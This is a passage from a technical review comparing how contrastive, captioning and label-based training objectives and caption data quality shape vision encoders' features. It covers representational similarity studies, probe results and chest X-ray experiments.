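CLIP gains 8.4 points between the smallest and the largest encoder, while the label-trained models gain about one point. Without the two datasets of text in images, CLIP still leads by 5.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 7.6 for ViT-L, so reading printed text explains only part of its lead. The largest CLIP model, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, had the best score, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on 21 of the 27 datasets.

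So the finding that text brings no benefit holds for ResNet-50s but not for larger encoders. Large networks usually need more data to outperform smaller ones, and 14 million images may have been too few for a ViT-L. In that case, CLIP's advantage in the table would come from its 400 million training examples rather than its objective. CIFAR-100 remains an exception at every size, with the label-trained ViT-L scoring 89.0% and CLIP's 87.5%. Devillers and colleagues might still have seen little advantage for CLIP if they had tested larger encoders on the same datasets.

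The suite is also biased. Radford and colleagues admit that they assembled it while developing CLIP, and that their choice of datasets evolved along with the model's abilities. It includes tasks such as guessing the country where a photo was taken, which obviously favor a model trained on images from across the web. Neither set of tests is neutral, and the ranking of CLIP and BiT-M depends on which one is used.

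Later evidence goes against Devillers and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP outperformed VirTex and ICMLM because predicting exact words scales badly. If that were so, captioning should fall further behind as the dataset grows. But a ResNet-50 that Radford and colleagues trained to caption CLIP's training images scored 65.2% on ImageNet, closing 14.5 of the 22.6 points between VirTex and CLIP. Captioning encoders that Tschannen and colleagues trained on a billion pairs almost caught up with contrastive ones under an attention probe.

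### Similarity across 64 models

A comparison of six models can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data. A larger collection might, if it included models that share one and differ in the other. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues compared 64 vision models, grouped by objective, training data, architecture and size. They were examining the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that the features of different models converge as the models improve, whatever their data or objective.

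Their measure of similarity between two models is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, a close relative of representational similarity analysis. Both models process the same $n$ images. Their features form two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

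where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when their arrangements have nothing in common. The two models' vectors can have different lengths.

Ciernik and colleagues suspected that the similarity between two models depends on the test images. They therefore computed CKA for every pair of the 64 models (2,016 pairs) on each of 23 datasets, which ranged from ImageNet and pet photos to satellite pictures and medical scans. Then, for each pair of datasets, they correlated the 2,016 similarities from one with those from the other. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are relatively alike on one dataset also tend to be relatively alike on the other. They call this consistency.

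The correlation averaged 0.756 across all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Similarity rankings therefore carry over fairly well from one dataset to another, but the similarity values do not. An analysis on a single set of images, like the one by Devillers and colleagues, gives a reasonable idea of which models resemble each other, but the exact distances are less meaningful.

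The objective separated the models more clearly than architecture or size did. In maps that place similar models close together, all the image-text models formed one cluster and most of the image-only models formed another. The image-text models were the most similar to one another, across convolutional networks and Transformers and across several collections of web data. This agrees with the 2021 result, where the image-text models were also separate from the others. Image-only models were less alike, but their similarities were the most consistent from dataset to dataset. Models trained on labels were the least consistent, especially when compared with image-text models.

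Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions both teach a model particular categories, so its features fit images of those categories better than others. Image-only training sets no categories, so the features may fit unfamiliar images more evenly. They also mention that the choice of layer could explain the difference, an uncertainty that also applied to CLIP in the earlier study. They usually took image-only features from a pooling layer, which may be further from the training task than the layers they used for the other models.

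### Objective against data

The paper's title implies more than its collection of models can support, as counting them by objective and training data shows.

| Objective | ImageNet, either version | 142 to 700 million images | Billions of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| category labels | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| images only | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| image-text | 0 | 7 | 7 |

All the label-trained models trained on ImageNet, and none of the image-text models did, so a difference between these two groups could come from the objective, the data or both. Ciernik and colleagues note this confound. Label-trained and image-only models are easier to compare, because about twenty label-trained models and 16 image-only ones trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. The image-text models have no such match. The closest are the four image-only models in the middle column, all versions of DINOv2, which trained on a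 different collection of pictures.

As a control, the researchers chose six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-L for each of the three objectives, and measured how consistently each one related to every group. Image-only models were the most consistent group whichever reference they used, so architecture and model size do not explain the pattern. Training data still might, since the reference models kept their original training sets. But the image-only pair is evidence against dataset size as the main cause, because SimCLR learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million images and DINOv2 from 142 million, and both gave the same ordering.

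Another control held the objective fixed and changed the data. It compared four convolutional networks trained to label ImageNet with the same four trained to label Places365, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and forests. The networks trained on Places365 were more consistent with one another than those trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the subject matter of the training data noticeably affects consistency, and that their finding about the objective applies to models trained on large and varied datasets.

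The result also depends on the similarity measure. Under linear CKA, image-text models were more consistent with one another than label-trained models were, but a version of CKA that emphasises each image's nearest neighbours reversed this order. The training objective still mattered more than architecture or size. Contrastive image-text training seems to make the broad layout of images consistent across models, but the fine layout less so.

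A larger gap for this comparison is that the study includes no captioning or text-unmasking models. All 14 of its image-text models are contrastive: CLIP and its open reproductions, ALIGN (which is trained like CLIP), and SigLIP. The results can show how learning from text differs from learning without it, but not whether matching captions leads to different features than writing them.

Finally, Ciernik and colleagues asked whether models with similar features also get similar scores. On datasets with closely related classes, such as flowers or pets, two models that scored well nearly always had similar features. On ImageNet the link between features and scores was weak, and many pairs of models scored well with quite different features. The researchers think there is more than one way to do well on a varied dataset with rich backgrounds. Similar scores for CLIP and BiT-M on a broad test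 are therefore poor evidence that the two have learned the same things, as we would expect from the toy models above.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines whether models develop similar features because their training data or their tasks overlap. According to the summary in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), both kinds of overlap are associated with more similar features, and the effect is strongest when models share both. This fits the tight cluster of image-text models, which share a task and train on much the same kind of web data.

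Mahner and Lam (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reach a conclusion that seems opposite to Ciernik's. For each of 162 vision models, they broke down the similarities between objects into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared in the other models. The models' objectives, training data, architecture, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were universal. The universal dimensions were easier to interpret than the model-specific ones and more closely related to what an image shows. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects.

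The two findings can both be true, because Ciernik and colleagues compared whole arrangements of images, while Mahner and Lam looked for single components that recur. Two families of models can share core dimensions, such as one for animals and one for food, but weight them differently and differ in their remaining dimensions. If that is the case here, the objective would affect how much weight each dimension gets more than which things the features represent.

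Comparing models trained on the same data with different objectives would tell us more about the objectives than adding further models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does this for 35 vision models, so differences in training data can't explain the differences between them. Its four families are convolutional networks and Transformers, each trained either with labels or on images alone. None of the models learned from text, so the study doesn't compare the image-text objectives.

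## Contrastive and captioning training compared on the same data

Several research teams have trained contrastive and captioning models on the same image-text pairs. Radford and colleagues did this in 2021, while deciding how to train CLIP. Captioning performed clearly worse, and for the next two years most people who trained image encoders on web text left it out or used it only alongside a contrastive loss.

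### The efficiency curves from 2021

Radford and colleagues trained three models on CLIP's data and tracked their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet as the number of training images grew. The first was a captioner that used a ResNet-50 to encode the image and a Transformer to predict the text token by token. The second predicted the text as a bag of words, ignoring word order, which Desai and Johnson also tried with VirTex. The third also treated the text as a bag of words but learned to match texts with images instead of predicting their words.

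Captioning needed about three times as many images as bag-of-words prediction to reach the same accuracy. Contrastive training needed a quarter as many as bag-of-words prediction, which made it about twelve times as efficient as captioning.

Radford and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting the exact words of web text, which is often only loosely related to the image. The photo of the dog on the beach might come with the text "Max loves his holidays". A captioner has to predict every word, including the name, which the photo doesn't reveal, while a contrastive model may be able to match the text to the photo because holidays are associated with beaches.

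The factor of twelve combines two changes. The fourfold gain compares matching with predicting on the same form of text, but both models ignore word order. The threefold loss compares two ways of predicting words. No two curves compare captioning with matching using the same text model.

The curves also measure only zero-shot accuracy. For a later test of the features, Radford and colleagues trained a captioning ResNet-50 on the full CLIP dataset for as many passes as the contrastive one. The captioning model condenses each image into four vectors, which a language model processes as if they were the first tokens of the text. Radford and colleagues then fitted linear probes to both encoders on 27 datasets. The contrastive encoder averaged 75.8 against 71.8 for the captioning encoder. It scored higher on 24 datasets, with its largest leads on bird species (56.4 against 44.2), CIFAR-100 (70.3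 against 61.7) and traffic signs (82.4 against 73.8). The captioning encoder scored higher on the sentences shown as images (76.8 against 72.6).

An average gap of four points is much smaller than one would expect from the zero-shot curves. The captioning encoder scored about two points higher than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, which averaged 69.9. So the encoder had learned a good deal from captioning web data, and its weakness was mostly in turning that knowledge into zero-shot predictions.

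### Equal data, equal compute

Tschannen and colleagues tested captioning again in 2023, with newer encoders. They started from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion web images with 12 billion alt-texts in many languages. They kept a billion image-text pairs from English websites, filtering only by the text. The collection excludes images from their tests.

The captioning model, Cap, has a ViT image encoder and a Transformer decoder of the same width but half the depth. The decoder attends to all the region vectors through cross-attention. CapPa is the same model trained with parallel prediction on 75% of the examples. The contrastive baseline is a CLIP model retrained for the comparison, with image and text encoders of equal size. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, a billion training examples took 454 chip-hours for Cap and 444 for the retrained CLIP. With a ViT-L/14, they took 1,570 for Cap and 1,596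 for CLIP. Each model trained on up to nine billion examples, or nine passes through the data.

Batch size was the only setting they deliberately left unequal. Contrastive training improved with batches above about 8,000 but captioning did not, so they trained the CLIP baseline at both 8,000 and 16,000. The figures here are for the larger batch, which is the harder comparison for captioning.

In the main test, each image encoder was frozen and a new decoder was trained on top of it to classify images, write captions and answer questions. Captions were scored with CIDEr and the other tasks by accuracy.

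| Image encoder | Pretraining | ImageNet | COCO captions | Questions about text in images | General questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Cap | 80.2 | 117.5 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | CapPa | 81.3 | 117.9 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | retrained CLIP | 81.4 | 116.3 | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | CapPa | 84.4 | 125.8 | 65.6 | 70.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | retrained CLIP | 84.7 | 123.2 | 61.3 | 68.5 |

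The two objectives perform almost equally on ImageNet, and contrastive training leads by about one point in classifying scenes and dishes. Captioning does better on every task where the decoder has to write text or answer questions, and its lead is by far the largest on questions about text in images. On those questions, the smallest CapPa encoder, a ViT-S/16, scored 58.4, while a contrastive ViT-B/16 scored 56.5 with nearly four times as much computation per image.

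The size of CapPa's lead over the contrastive encoder depends on the decoder. When Tschannen and colleagues attached the ViT-B/16 encoders to a frozen T5 and trained only the cross-attention, CapPa's lead grew from 1.6 points to 6.5 on VQAv2 (63.3 against 56.8) and from 1.6 to 8.1 on COCO captions. With a frozen GPT-2, the captioning encoder's lead shrank. Both setups leave few weights to train, so the number of trainable weights alone doesn't determine how much a captioning encoder helps.

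### Classification with few labels, many labels and fine-tuning

With ten labelled images per class, each objective had its own strengths.

| Ten-shot accuracy | Cap, ViT-B/16 | CapPa, ViT-B/16 | Retrained CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CapPa, ViT-L/14 | Retrained CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.2 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| pet breeds | 83.7 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
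| car models | 84.2 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 92.2 | 89.2 |

The strong results on pets and cars raised the question of whether captioning helps generally with classes that look alike. Tschannen and colleagues sorted twelve datasets into fine-grained and coarse before running anything on them, so the results could not influence the sorting. They then trained attention probes on the full training sets. With a ViT-L/14, CapPa was ahead on five of the six fine-grained sets (dogs, flowers, birds, pets and cars) and behind on food. The retrained CLIP led on five of the six coarse sets, by at most 0.7 points. The results were less consistent with a ViT-B/16, where CapPa scored 54.2% on birds, compared with 76.3% for Cap and 78.1% for the retrained CLIP. That gap did not recur in the larger model.

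After the whole encoder was fine-tuned on ImageNet, the contrastive model was still slightly more accurate than the captioning models. With ViT-B/16, the retrained CLIP reached 84.9%, CapPa 84.4% and Cap 83.9%. With ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, CLIP reached 88.1% and CapPa 87.7%.

Because WebLI might happen to suit captioning, Tschannen and colleagues repeated some of the training on LAION-400M, a public dataset whose creators had used an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and text did not seem to match. That filter might be expected to favour a contrastive model. In ten-shot classification the order stayed the same, with CapPa comparable to the retrained CLIP and better than Cap. The repeat provides less evidence about captioning's lead on question answering, since the published comparison on LAION-400M covers classification.

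### Growth with size and training

Captioning's weakest result is zero-shot accuracy, and it improves quickly with the size of the model. These are ImageNet scores after nine billion examples.

| Encoder | Zero-shot, CapPa | Zero-shot, retrained CLIP | Ten-shot, CapPa | Ten-shot, retrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 35.1 | 52.8 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| ViT-M/16 | 43.0 | 58.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
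| ViT-B/16 | 52.7 | 64.1 | 59.1 | 59.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 69.8 |

Captioning trails contrastive training by 17.7 points in zero-shot evaluation with the smallest encoder and by 7.4 with the largest. In ten-shot evaluation, it trails by 7.1 points with the smallest encoder but leads by 0.8 with the largest. A comparison limited to small encoders would have made captioning look much worse.

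With a ViT-B/16, Cap fell further behind the retrained CLIP as training lengthened, trailing it in ten-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points after 900 million examples, 1.7 after three billion and 2.5 after nine billion. This slightly supports critics' prediction that captioning would scale poorly. But CapPa's deficit never exceeded 0.7 points, and Cap's did not grow when a trained decoder did the classifying (1.5, 1.0 and 1.2 points). The averaged features of a plain captioner therefore seem to scale slightly worse only in how easily a linear classifier can use them.

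### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from using zero-shot accuracy to judge image features, because the score depends on the text side as well. A captioner that scores class names has a particular handicap, which a standard identity makes visible. For a text $T$ and an image $I$,

$$\log p(T\mid I)=\log p(T)+\log\frac{p(T\mid I)}{p(T)}$$

The first term on the right is how common the text is in general, and the second is how much the image raises its probability. A captioner's score is the sum of both, while a contrastive model at its optimum learns only the second, up to a constant. Suppose "goldfish" is a hundred times as common a caption as "axolotl", and a photo of an axolotl makes "axolotl" fifty times more likely than usual while leaving "goldfish" unchanged. The captioner then gives "goldfish" twice the probability of "axolotl", even though its image encoder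 has detected strong evidence for "axolotl".

Tschannen and colleagues then froze each image encoder and trained a new text encoder to match it, using 12 billion image-text pairs. With a ViT-B/16, CapPa reached 70.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and the retrained CLIP reached 70.0%. With a ViT-L/14, CapPa led by 77.5% to 76.6%. The captioner's features had trailed by eleven points when its own decoder did the scoring, but they were as good as contrastive ones once a suitable text encoder was available. CLIP was still better at finding the right COCO photo for a caption (40.1% against 38.6% with a ViT-B/16), a task closer to its training.

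The gap between captioning and contrastive training also depends on the image encoder. Tschannen and colleagues trained Cap and CLIP for 900 million examples each with a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16. Captioning's zero-shot deficit was largest with the ResNet-50, the encoder Radford and colleagues used for their curves. It was smaller with the ViT-B/32 and smallest with the ViT-B/16. Ten-shot differences were generally smaller than zero-shot ones, and they almost disappeared with the ViT-B/16.

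The number of region vectors can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 both produce 49. Still, captioning gained from the change from a ViT-B/32 to a ViT-B/16, which produces 196 region vectors without having a larger capacity. This may be because a decoder that looks up individual regions has more use for a finer grid than a loss computed from a single pooled vector.

The last difference is the probe, the classifier fitted to a model's frozen features. Tschannen and colleagues fitted several kinds to the same ViT-B/16 features, using the full ImageNet training set.

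| Probe | Retrained CLIP | Cap | CapPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 80.2 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| small network on the averaged vector | 80.9 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| attention | 82.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

Replacing the linear layer with a small nonlinear network narrows CapPa's deficit only from 1.9 points to 1.5. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each region, narrows it to 0.6. So the captioning features do contain information about the classes, but some of it is in particular regions and averaging dilutes it. With a ViT-L/14, the attention probe leaves a gap of only 0.1 points (85.9 against 85.8).

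The effect is far larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier model misclassified them. CapPa scored 22.1% there with a linear probe and 41.5% with an attention probe, while the retrained CLIP scored 40.3% and 37.2%. Captioning therefore appears to make an encoder much less robust than contrastive training does if only the linear probe is used, but slightly more robust if only the attention probe is used.

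With a linear probe on ImageNet, contrastive training led captioning by 8.1 points in the 2021 study's ResNet-50s and by 2.5 in the 2023 study's ViT-B/16s. An attention probe reduces the gap to 1.0, and parallel prediction to 0.6. The drop from 8.1 to 2.5 is not purely the effect of the encoder, because the dataset and decoder also changed. But none of these results suggest that web captions are too hard to predict for an image encoder to learn from them. The remaining advantage of contrastive training is convenience, since its features work well as a single vector that can be compared or classified with little computation. The decoder of a captioning model is better at telling a correct caption from a scrambled one, which a later section covers.

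### When the encoder keeps learning

The 2023 tests froze the image encoder. Brown and colleagues instead studied encoders that keep learning alongside a language model, as they do in many current multimodal systems. For their matched comparison, they pretrained four copies of a ViT with 400 million weights, using the images' original alt-text wherever the objective needed text. The compute budget was enough for Cap to see two billion pairs. The researchers then trained each encoder jointly with a new language model of 1.7 billion weights, tuned the combined model on questions about images, and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks. The ImageNet accuracy in the table comes from a linear probe before the joint training.

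| Encoder pretraining | ImageNet | All questions about images | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Cap | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 50.1 |
| images only | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| none | – | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 |

Cap's clearest advantage over contrastive training is a three-point lead on the vision-centric benchmarks, which test skills such as counting and judging which object is nearer. Its lead on the overall average is 0.8 points, and Brown and colleagues treat scores within one point of the best as equally good. With a language model of 4 billion weights, the two methods were nearly level, at 46.6 and 46.5.

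Captioning no longer has its large lead on text in images. Joint training with long, machine-written captions gives any encoder a lot of training in reading text, which could make up for what it did not learn in contrastive pretraining. The encoder that started from random weights and used its whole training budget for joint training did best on text and charts. Brown and colleagues froze only the contrastive encoder, whose average fell to 45.5, so they did not test how a frozen captioning encoder performs in this setup.

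So far, the evidence that parallel prediction helps comes mainly from one group's training setup. CapPa scored 2.4 points below Cap on the ImageNet probe, whereas Tschannen and colleagues had found it 0.6 points above with a linear probe. Short training probably doesn't explain the difference, because parallel prediction already helped after 900 million examples in their 2023 experiments. The studies differ in data, optimiser and encoder size, and any of these could be responsible.

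*OpenVision 2* removes the contrastive loss from its predecessor, OpenVision, which trained a ViT-L/14 with both contrastive and captioning losses. Inside the same multimodal language model, the caption-only encoder scored 68.9 on questions about text in images, compared with 68.3 for OpenVision, and 73.4 against 73.3 on a general benchmark. It did worse on questions about charts (62.3 against 68.0), though a larger pair of encoders showed no such drop. Training the caption-only ViT-L/14 took 57 hours instead of 83.

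The comparison is only partly matched, because the new recipe also uses improved machine-written captions and hides about two-thirds of the region vectors from the decoder, which accounts for some of the time saved. It is good evidence that an encoder for a language model can be trained without the contrastive loss, but weaker evidence about what that loss contributes when everything else stays the same.

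### Chest X-rays, whole images and regions

All of these studies trained on general web images and compared objectives that treat a caption as a description of the whole picture. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?*, changed both the kind of images and the kind of objectives. They trained a ViT-L/14 from random weights on 100,000 chest X-ray studies with their radiology reports, once for each of nine objectives, then froze the encoders and trained a new output network for each task.

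Three of the objectives are global and use the whole report: contrastive training with CLIP's loss, contrastive training with the sigmoid loss, and captioning. Two are local and use phrases from the report, each paired with a box around the part of the chest it describes. Local captioning trains a decoder to write the phrase for a given box, to locate the box for a given phrase, or to produce both from the name of a body part. Local contrastive training matches the region vectors inside a box with the vector of its phrase. The other four combine a global objective with a local one.

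The table gives results for the five single objectives. Classification uses a linear probe for 14 diseases and is scored by AUC, the percent chance that an image with the disease ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 50. Abnormality detection is scored by average precision. The text tasks are scored by BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word sequences the generated text shares with the reference.

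| Objective | Classification | Detection | Writing reports | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| global contrastive | 65.3 | 2.69 | 2.92 | 20.88 |
| global sigmoid | 65.0 | 5.02 | 2.84 | 21.57 |
| global captioning | 64.5 | 3.82 | 3.08 | 24.03 |
| local contrastive | 63.5 | 6.56 | 3.16 | 28.55 |
| local captioning | below 63.5 | 5.64 | 3.12 | 26.39 |

Among the global objectives, much as on web data, contrastive training is slightly better for classification, at least with a linear probe, and captioning is better for producing text. Captioning's advantage in report writing held on every measure that Musinguzi and colleagues used, and was statistically significant. In question answering, its advantage depends on the measure. Global captioning came last of the five, at 19.43 compared with 21.65 for the sigmoid loss, on a score that checks whether the answer names the right medical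 findings and relations.

Among the local objectives the order reverses, with contrastive training ahead of captioning on detection, classification and question answering. Musinguzi and colleagues conclude that the merits of the two objectives depend on the scale at which they apply. A more specific possible explanation is how each version handles negatives. Gao and colleagues found that global contrastive training on chest X-rays often treats a true description as a wrong one. The local version avoids part of this problem by counting regions with the same phrase and body part as matching pairs, and captioning does not have the problem at either scale.

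The local objectives also use box annotations that the global ones don't, so their lead on detection reflects the extra annotation as well as the different objective. All the encoders are weak. An AUC of 65 is not far above guessing, and a detection score under 7 out of 100 is too low for clinical use. Musinguzi and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of the objectives could change with more images or with fine-tuning.

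Combining objectives helped on most tasks. For describing changes between two X-rays of the same patient, local contrastive training with global captioning gave the best BLEU-4 score, 47.96, compared with 46.83 for global captioning alone. However, on reports from two hospital collections that the decoder had not trained on, local and global captioning together scored best, at 3.27 and 3.01, while local contrastive training with global captioning scored 1.98 on both.

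## How the amount and quality of the data change the features

Santurkar and colleagues kept the contrastive objective and changed the data. To measure what the captions contribute, they compared CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each photo by cropping, mirroring, recolouring or blurring it, and trains the encoder to match copies of the same photo. Its loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second copy in place of the caption.

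Both methods used a ResNet-50 and the same images and alterations, but CLIP also needs a separate text encoder. SimCLR uses one network for both copies of a photo and compares each photo with about twice as many negatives as CLIP does.

### Captions compared with altered photos

The table gives linear-probe scores after training on about 120,000 COCO photos.

| Training on COCO | COCO's own objects | Average of 12 other datasets |
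|---|---|---|
| labels for 80 object classes | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| SimCLR | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| CLIP, one fixed caption per photo | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, a random one of five captions each time | 89.8 | 61.3 |

With one caption per photo, CLIP's average on the other datasets was only 1.5 points above SimCLR's. The lead grew to 5.3 points when CLIP was trained with a caption drawn from the photo's five each time the photo appeared. This version of CLIP is the closer match to SimCLR, which already gets newly augmented copies of each photo throughout training.

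The result depends on how the photos are altered during training. CLIP's usual recipe only crops each photo slightly, keeping at least 90% of its area. With that recipe, CLIP's average fell from 57.5 to 44.8. SimCLR's fell from 56.0 to 5.2, probably because it learns by matching two altered copies of a photo, and nearly identical copies are easy to match by colour and layout alone. If Santurkar and colleagues had trained each method with its usual alterations, SimCLR would have scored 11 points higher than CLIP, and they would have concluded that captions do harm.

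### Descriptive captions

On web data, the advantage of captions depended on the number of images. These are average scores on the same 12 datasets.

| Data and method | 100,000 images | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, SimCLR | 55.9 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 54.5 |
| Conceptual Captions, CLIP | 53.1 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| YFCC, SimCLR | 55.5 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 54.9 |
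| YFCC, CLIP | 34.7 | 39.5 | 58.8 | 63.9 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that captions hurt below roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC. SimCLR gained nothing from more images, so they wrote that captions can be worth more than any number of images. (The models with 2 million images made half as many passes through the data, which may have lowered their scores a little.)

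They explain the different thresholds by how descriptive the captions are, meaning how much of what the image shows is in the text. They estimated this by using BLIP, an existing image-text model, to score how well each caption fits its image. COCO scored highest and YFCC lowest. One COCO pair was worth about two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

The datasets also contain different images, so Santurkar and colleagues kept the images and generated new captions with BLIP. On 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP's average score rose from 34.7 to 54.8, so most of YFCC's deficit at this size came from its text. On Conceptual Captions, whose creators had already filtered the text heavily, the new captions added only 0.6 points. BLIP had been trained on many image-text pairs, so its captions also passed on some of what BLIP had learned about images.

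The contrastive loss pulls a photo's vector towards its caption's vector even when the caption doesn't describe the photo. If a dog photo is captioned "Finally some sun!", the encoder can lower the loss by representing brightness or some accidental detail of the photo. Over millions of pairs, these pulls point in many directions and mostly cancel, while captions containing the word "dog" keep pulling dog photos the same way. With 100,000 pairs, there may be too few of these descriptive captions. This would explain why CLIP trained on YFCC was 18.4 points behind CLIP trained on Conceptual Captions at 100,000 images but 1.4 points behind at 2 million.

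### Varying captions

People also describe the same thing in different words and mention different parts of a scene. To isolate this variability, Santurkar and colleagues built artificial captions from COCO's object labels. For the same photo, a complete caption with fixed wording is "A photo of a person, a tennis racket, a sports ball, a car," while an incomplete one with varied wording might be only "There is a woman."

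| Captions for COCO photos | One caption per photo | A random one of five |
|---|---|---|
| all objects, fixed wording | 59.2 | – |
| some objects, fixed wording | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| some objects, varied wording | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| written by people | 57.5 | 61.3 |

A mechanical list of objects produced better features than a human-written sentence when each photo had one caption, but human captions were better by about two points when each photo had five. Human captions therefore contain useful information beyond the object names, but a contrastive model has trouble learning it from a single caption per photo. If some captions say "dog" and others "puppy" or "pug", each word is rarer, and the text encoder has to learn that they are related. Several captions of the same photo link these words directly.

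More captions per image help up to a point. On 100,000 YFCC images, the average score was 54.8 with one BLIP caption per image, 58.8 with five and 59.1 with ten. But the average was 61.8 with 500,000 images and one BLIP caption per image, so the same number of captions worked better when spread over more images. Desai and Johnson had found the same for VirTex.

Two cheaper remedies gave smaller gains. Selecting web captions that a simple text classifier misclassified as COCO captions raised the score by 1.1 points on 100,000 images from Conceptual Captions and by 1.6 on 500,000 from YFCC. Training on five paraphrases of each caption, written by the language model GPT-J without access to the image, raised the score on COCO from 57.5 to 58.9, a little over a third of the gain from five human captions.

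### Do captioning and text-unmasking need the same captions?

A loss that predicts words can still learn from the useful words in an imperfect caption, because it scores each word separately. In "Max loves the beach", the model can't predict the name from the photo, but "beach" still gives the image encoder a useful signal. Varied wording also does only limited harm. If half of all annotators write "dog" and half write "puppy", a captioning model can at best give each word a probability of one half. That leaves a loss of 0.69, but the image encoder must still recognise the animal to reach it. Rare words remain a problem, because the training data contain few examples of each.

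*RedCaps* provides the most direct test with captioning, training the same captioning model, an updated VirTex, on several web collections. SBU contains captioned Flickr photos. The Reddit pairs come from 350 forums the researchers selected, many of them about pets, food or plants. The scores are linear-probe accuracies.

| Training data | Pairs | Pets | Food | Birds | Scenes | Average of seven datasets |
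|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBU | about 1 million | 61.8 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 61.3 | 44.5 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2.9 million | 69.9 | 57.3 | 16.1 | 70.0 | 46.8 |
| Reddit, 2020 only | 3.2 million | 87.0 | 79.1 | 30.6 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Reddit, all years | 12 million | 85.0 | 80.8 | 28.1 | 67.3 | 56.7 |

Switching from Conceptual Captions to a similar number of Reddit pairs raised the average by 8.4 points, while nearly quadrupling the Reddit data added only 1.5. Reddit users often name the exact species or dish, and their captions contain 95,777 different words that occur at least ten times, compared with 21,223 in Conceptual Captions. The large vocabulary evidently did not stop the captioning model from learning.

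The images changed along with the text, however, and pictures of pets and food from the chosen forums resemble several of the test sets. The model also had to predict the name of the forum, which works much like a category label. Conceptual Captions was slightly ahead on ImageNet (53.9% against 53.4% for all the Reddit data), so the best source for captioning depends on the test.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, contrastive training scored lower on ImageNet with longer captions rewritten by a language model than with original web text, while left-to-right captioning and masked diffusion captioning, a text-unmasking objective, both scored higher. Text-unmasking therefore seems to depend on captions much as captioning does, although the images also differed between the two datasets, and nobody has varied the captions' wording and completeness separately for either objective.

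Caption length probably explains why the contrastive score dropped even though BLIP's captions were beneficial. BLIP wrote short captions, which are hard to match unless the encoder represents the main objects. Lavoie and colleagues showed that contrastive models make little use of the text after a long caption's opening summary, whereas a word-predicting loss covers every sentence.

Looser filtering can also help both kinds of objective if it yields more data. Changpinyo and colleagues built Conceptual 12M by relaxing the filters behind Conceptual Captions, which gave them nearly four times as many pairs. Human raters judged that 76.6% of the texts fitted their images well, down from 90.3%. Pretraining on the larger set still raised the CIDEr score for captions of varied objects from 73.2 to 87.4, after fine-tuning on COCO in both cases. Without any fine-tuning, a model trained on the larger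 set to match images with texts ranked the right photo first for 42.5% of captions, up from 35.4%.

A random quarter of Conceptual 12M did about as well as the cleaner dataset of similar size, so the less precise text did little harm, and the gain from the full dataset came from its extra pairs. Like the masking-rate results, these apply only to the layers on top of frozen image encoders.

### Machine-written captions on web images

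Vision-language models can now write descriptive captions for millions of images. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation*, Lebailly, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) tested how much such captions help a model label image regions by comparing them with words. They trained a text encoder to match the region vectors of DINOv2, an image-only model, using either the original text or captions written by the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT.

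| Training images | Original captions | Machine-written captions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million web images | 35.6 | 42.2 |
| COCO | 40.8 | 43.3 |

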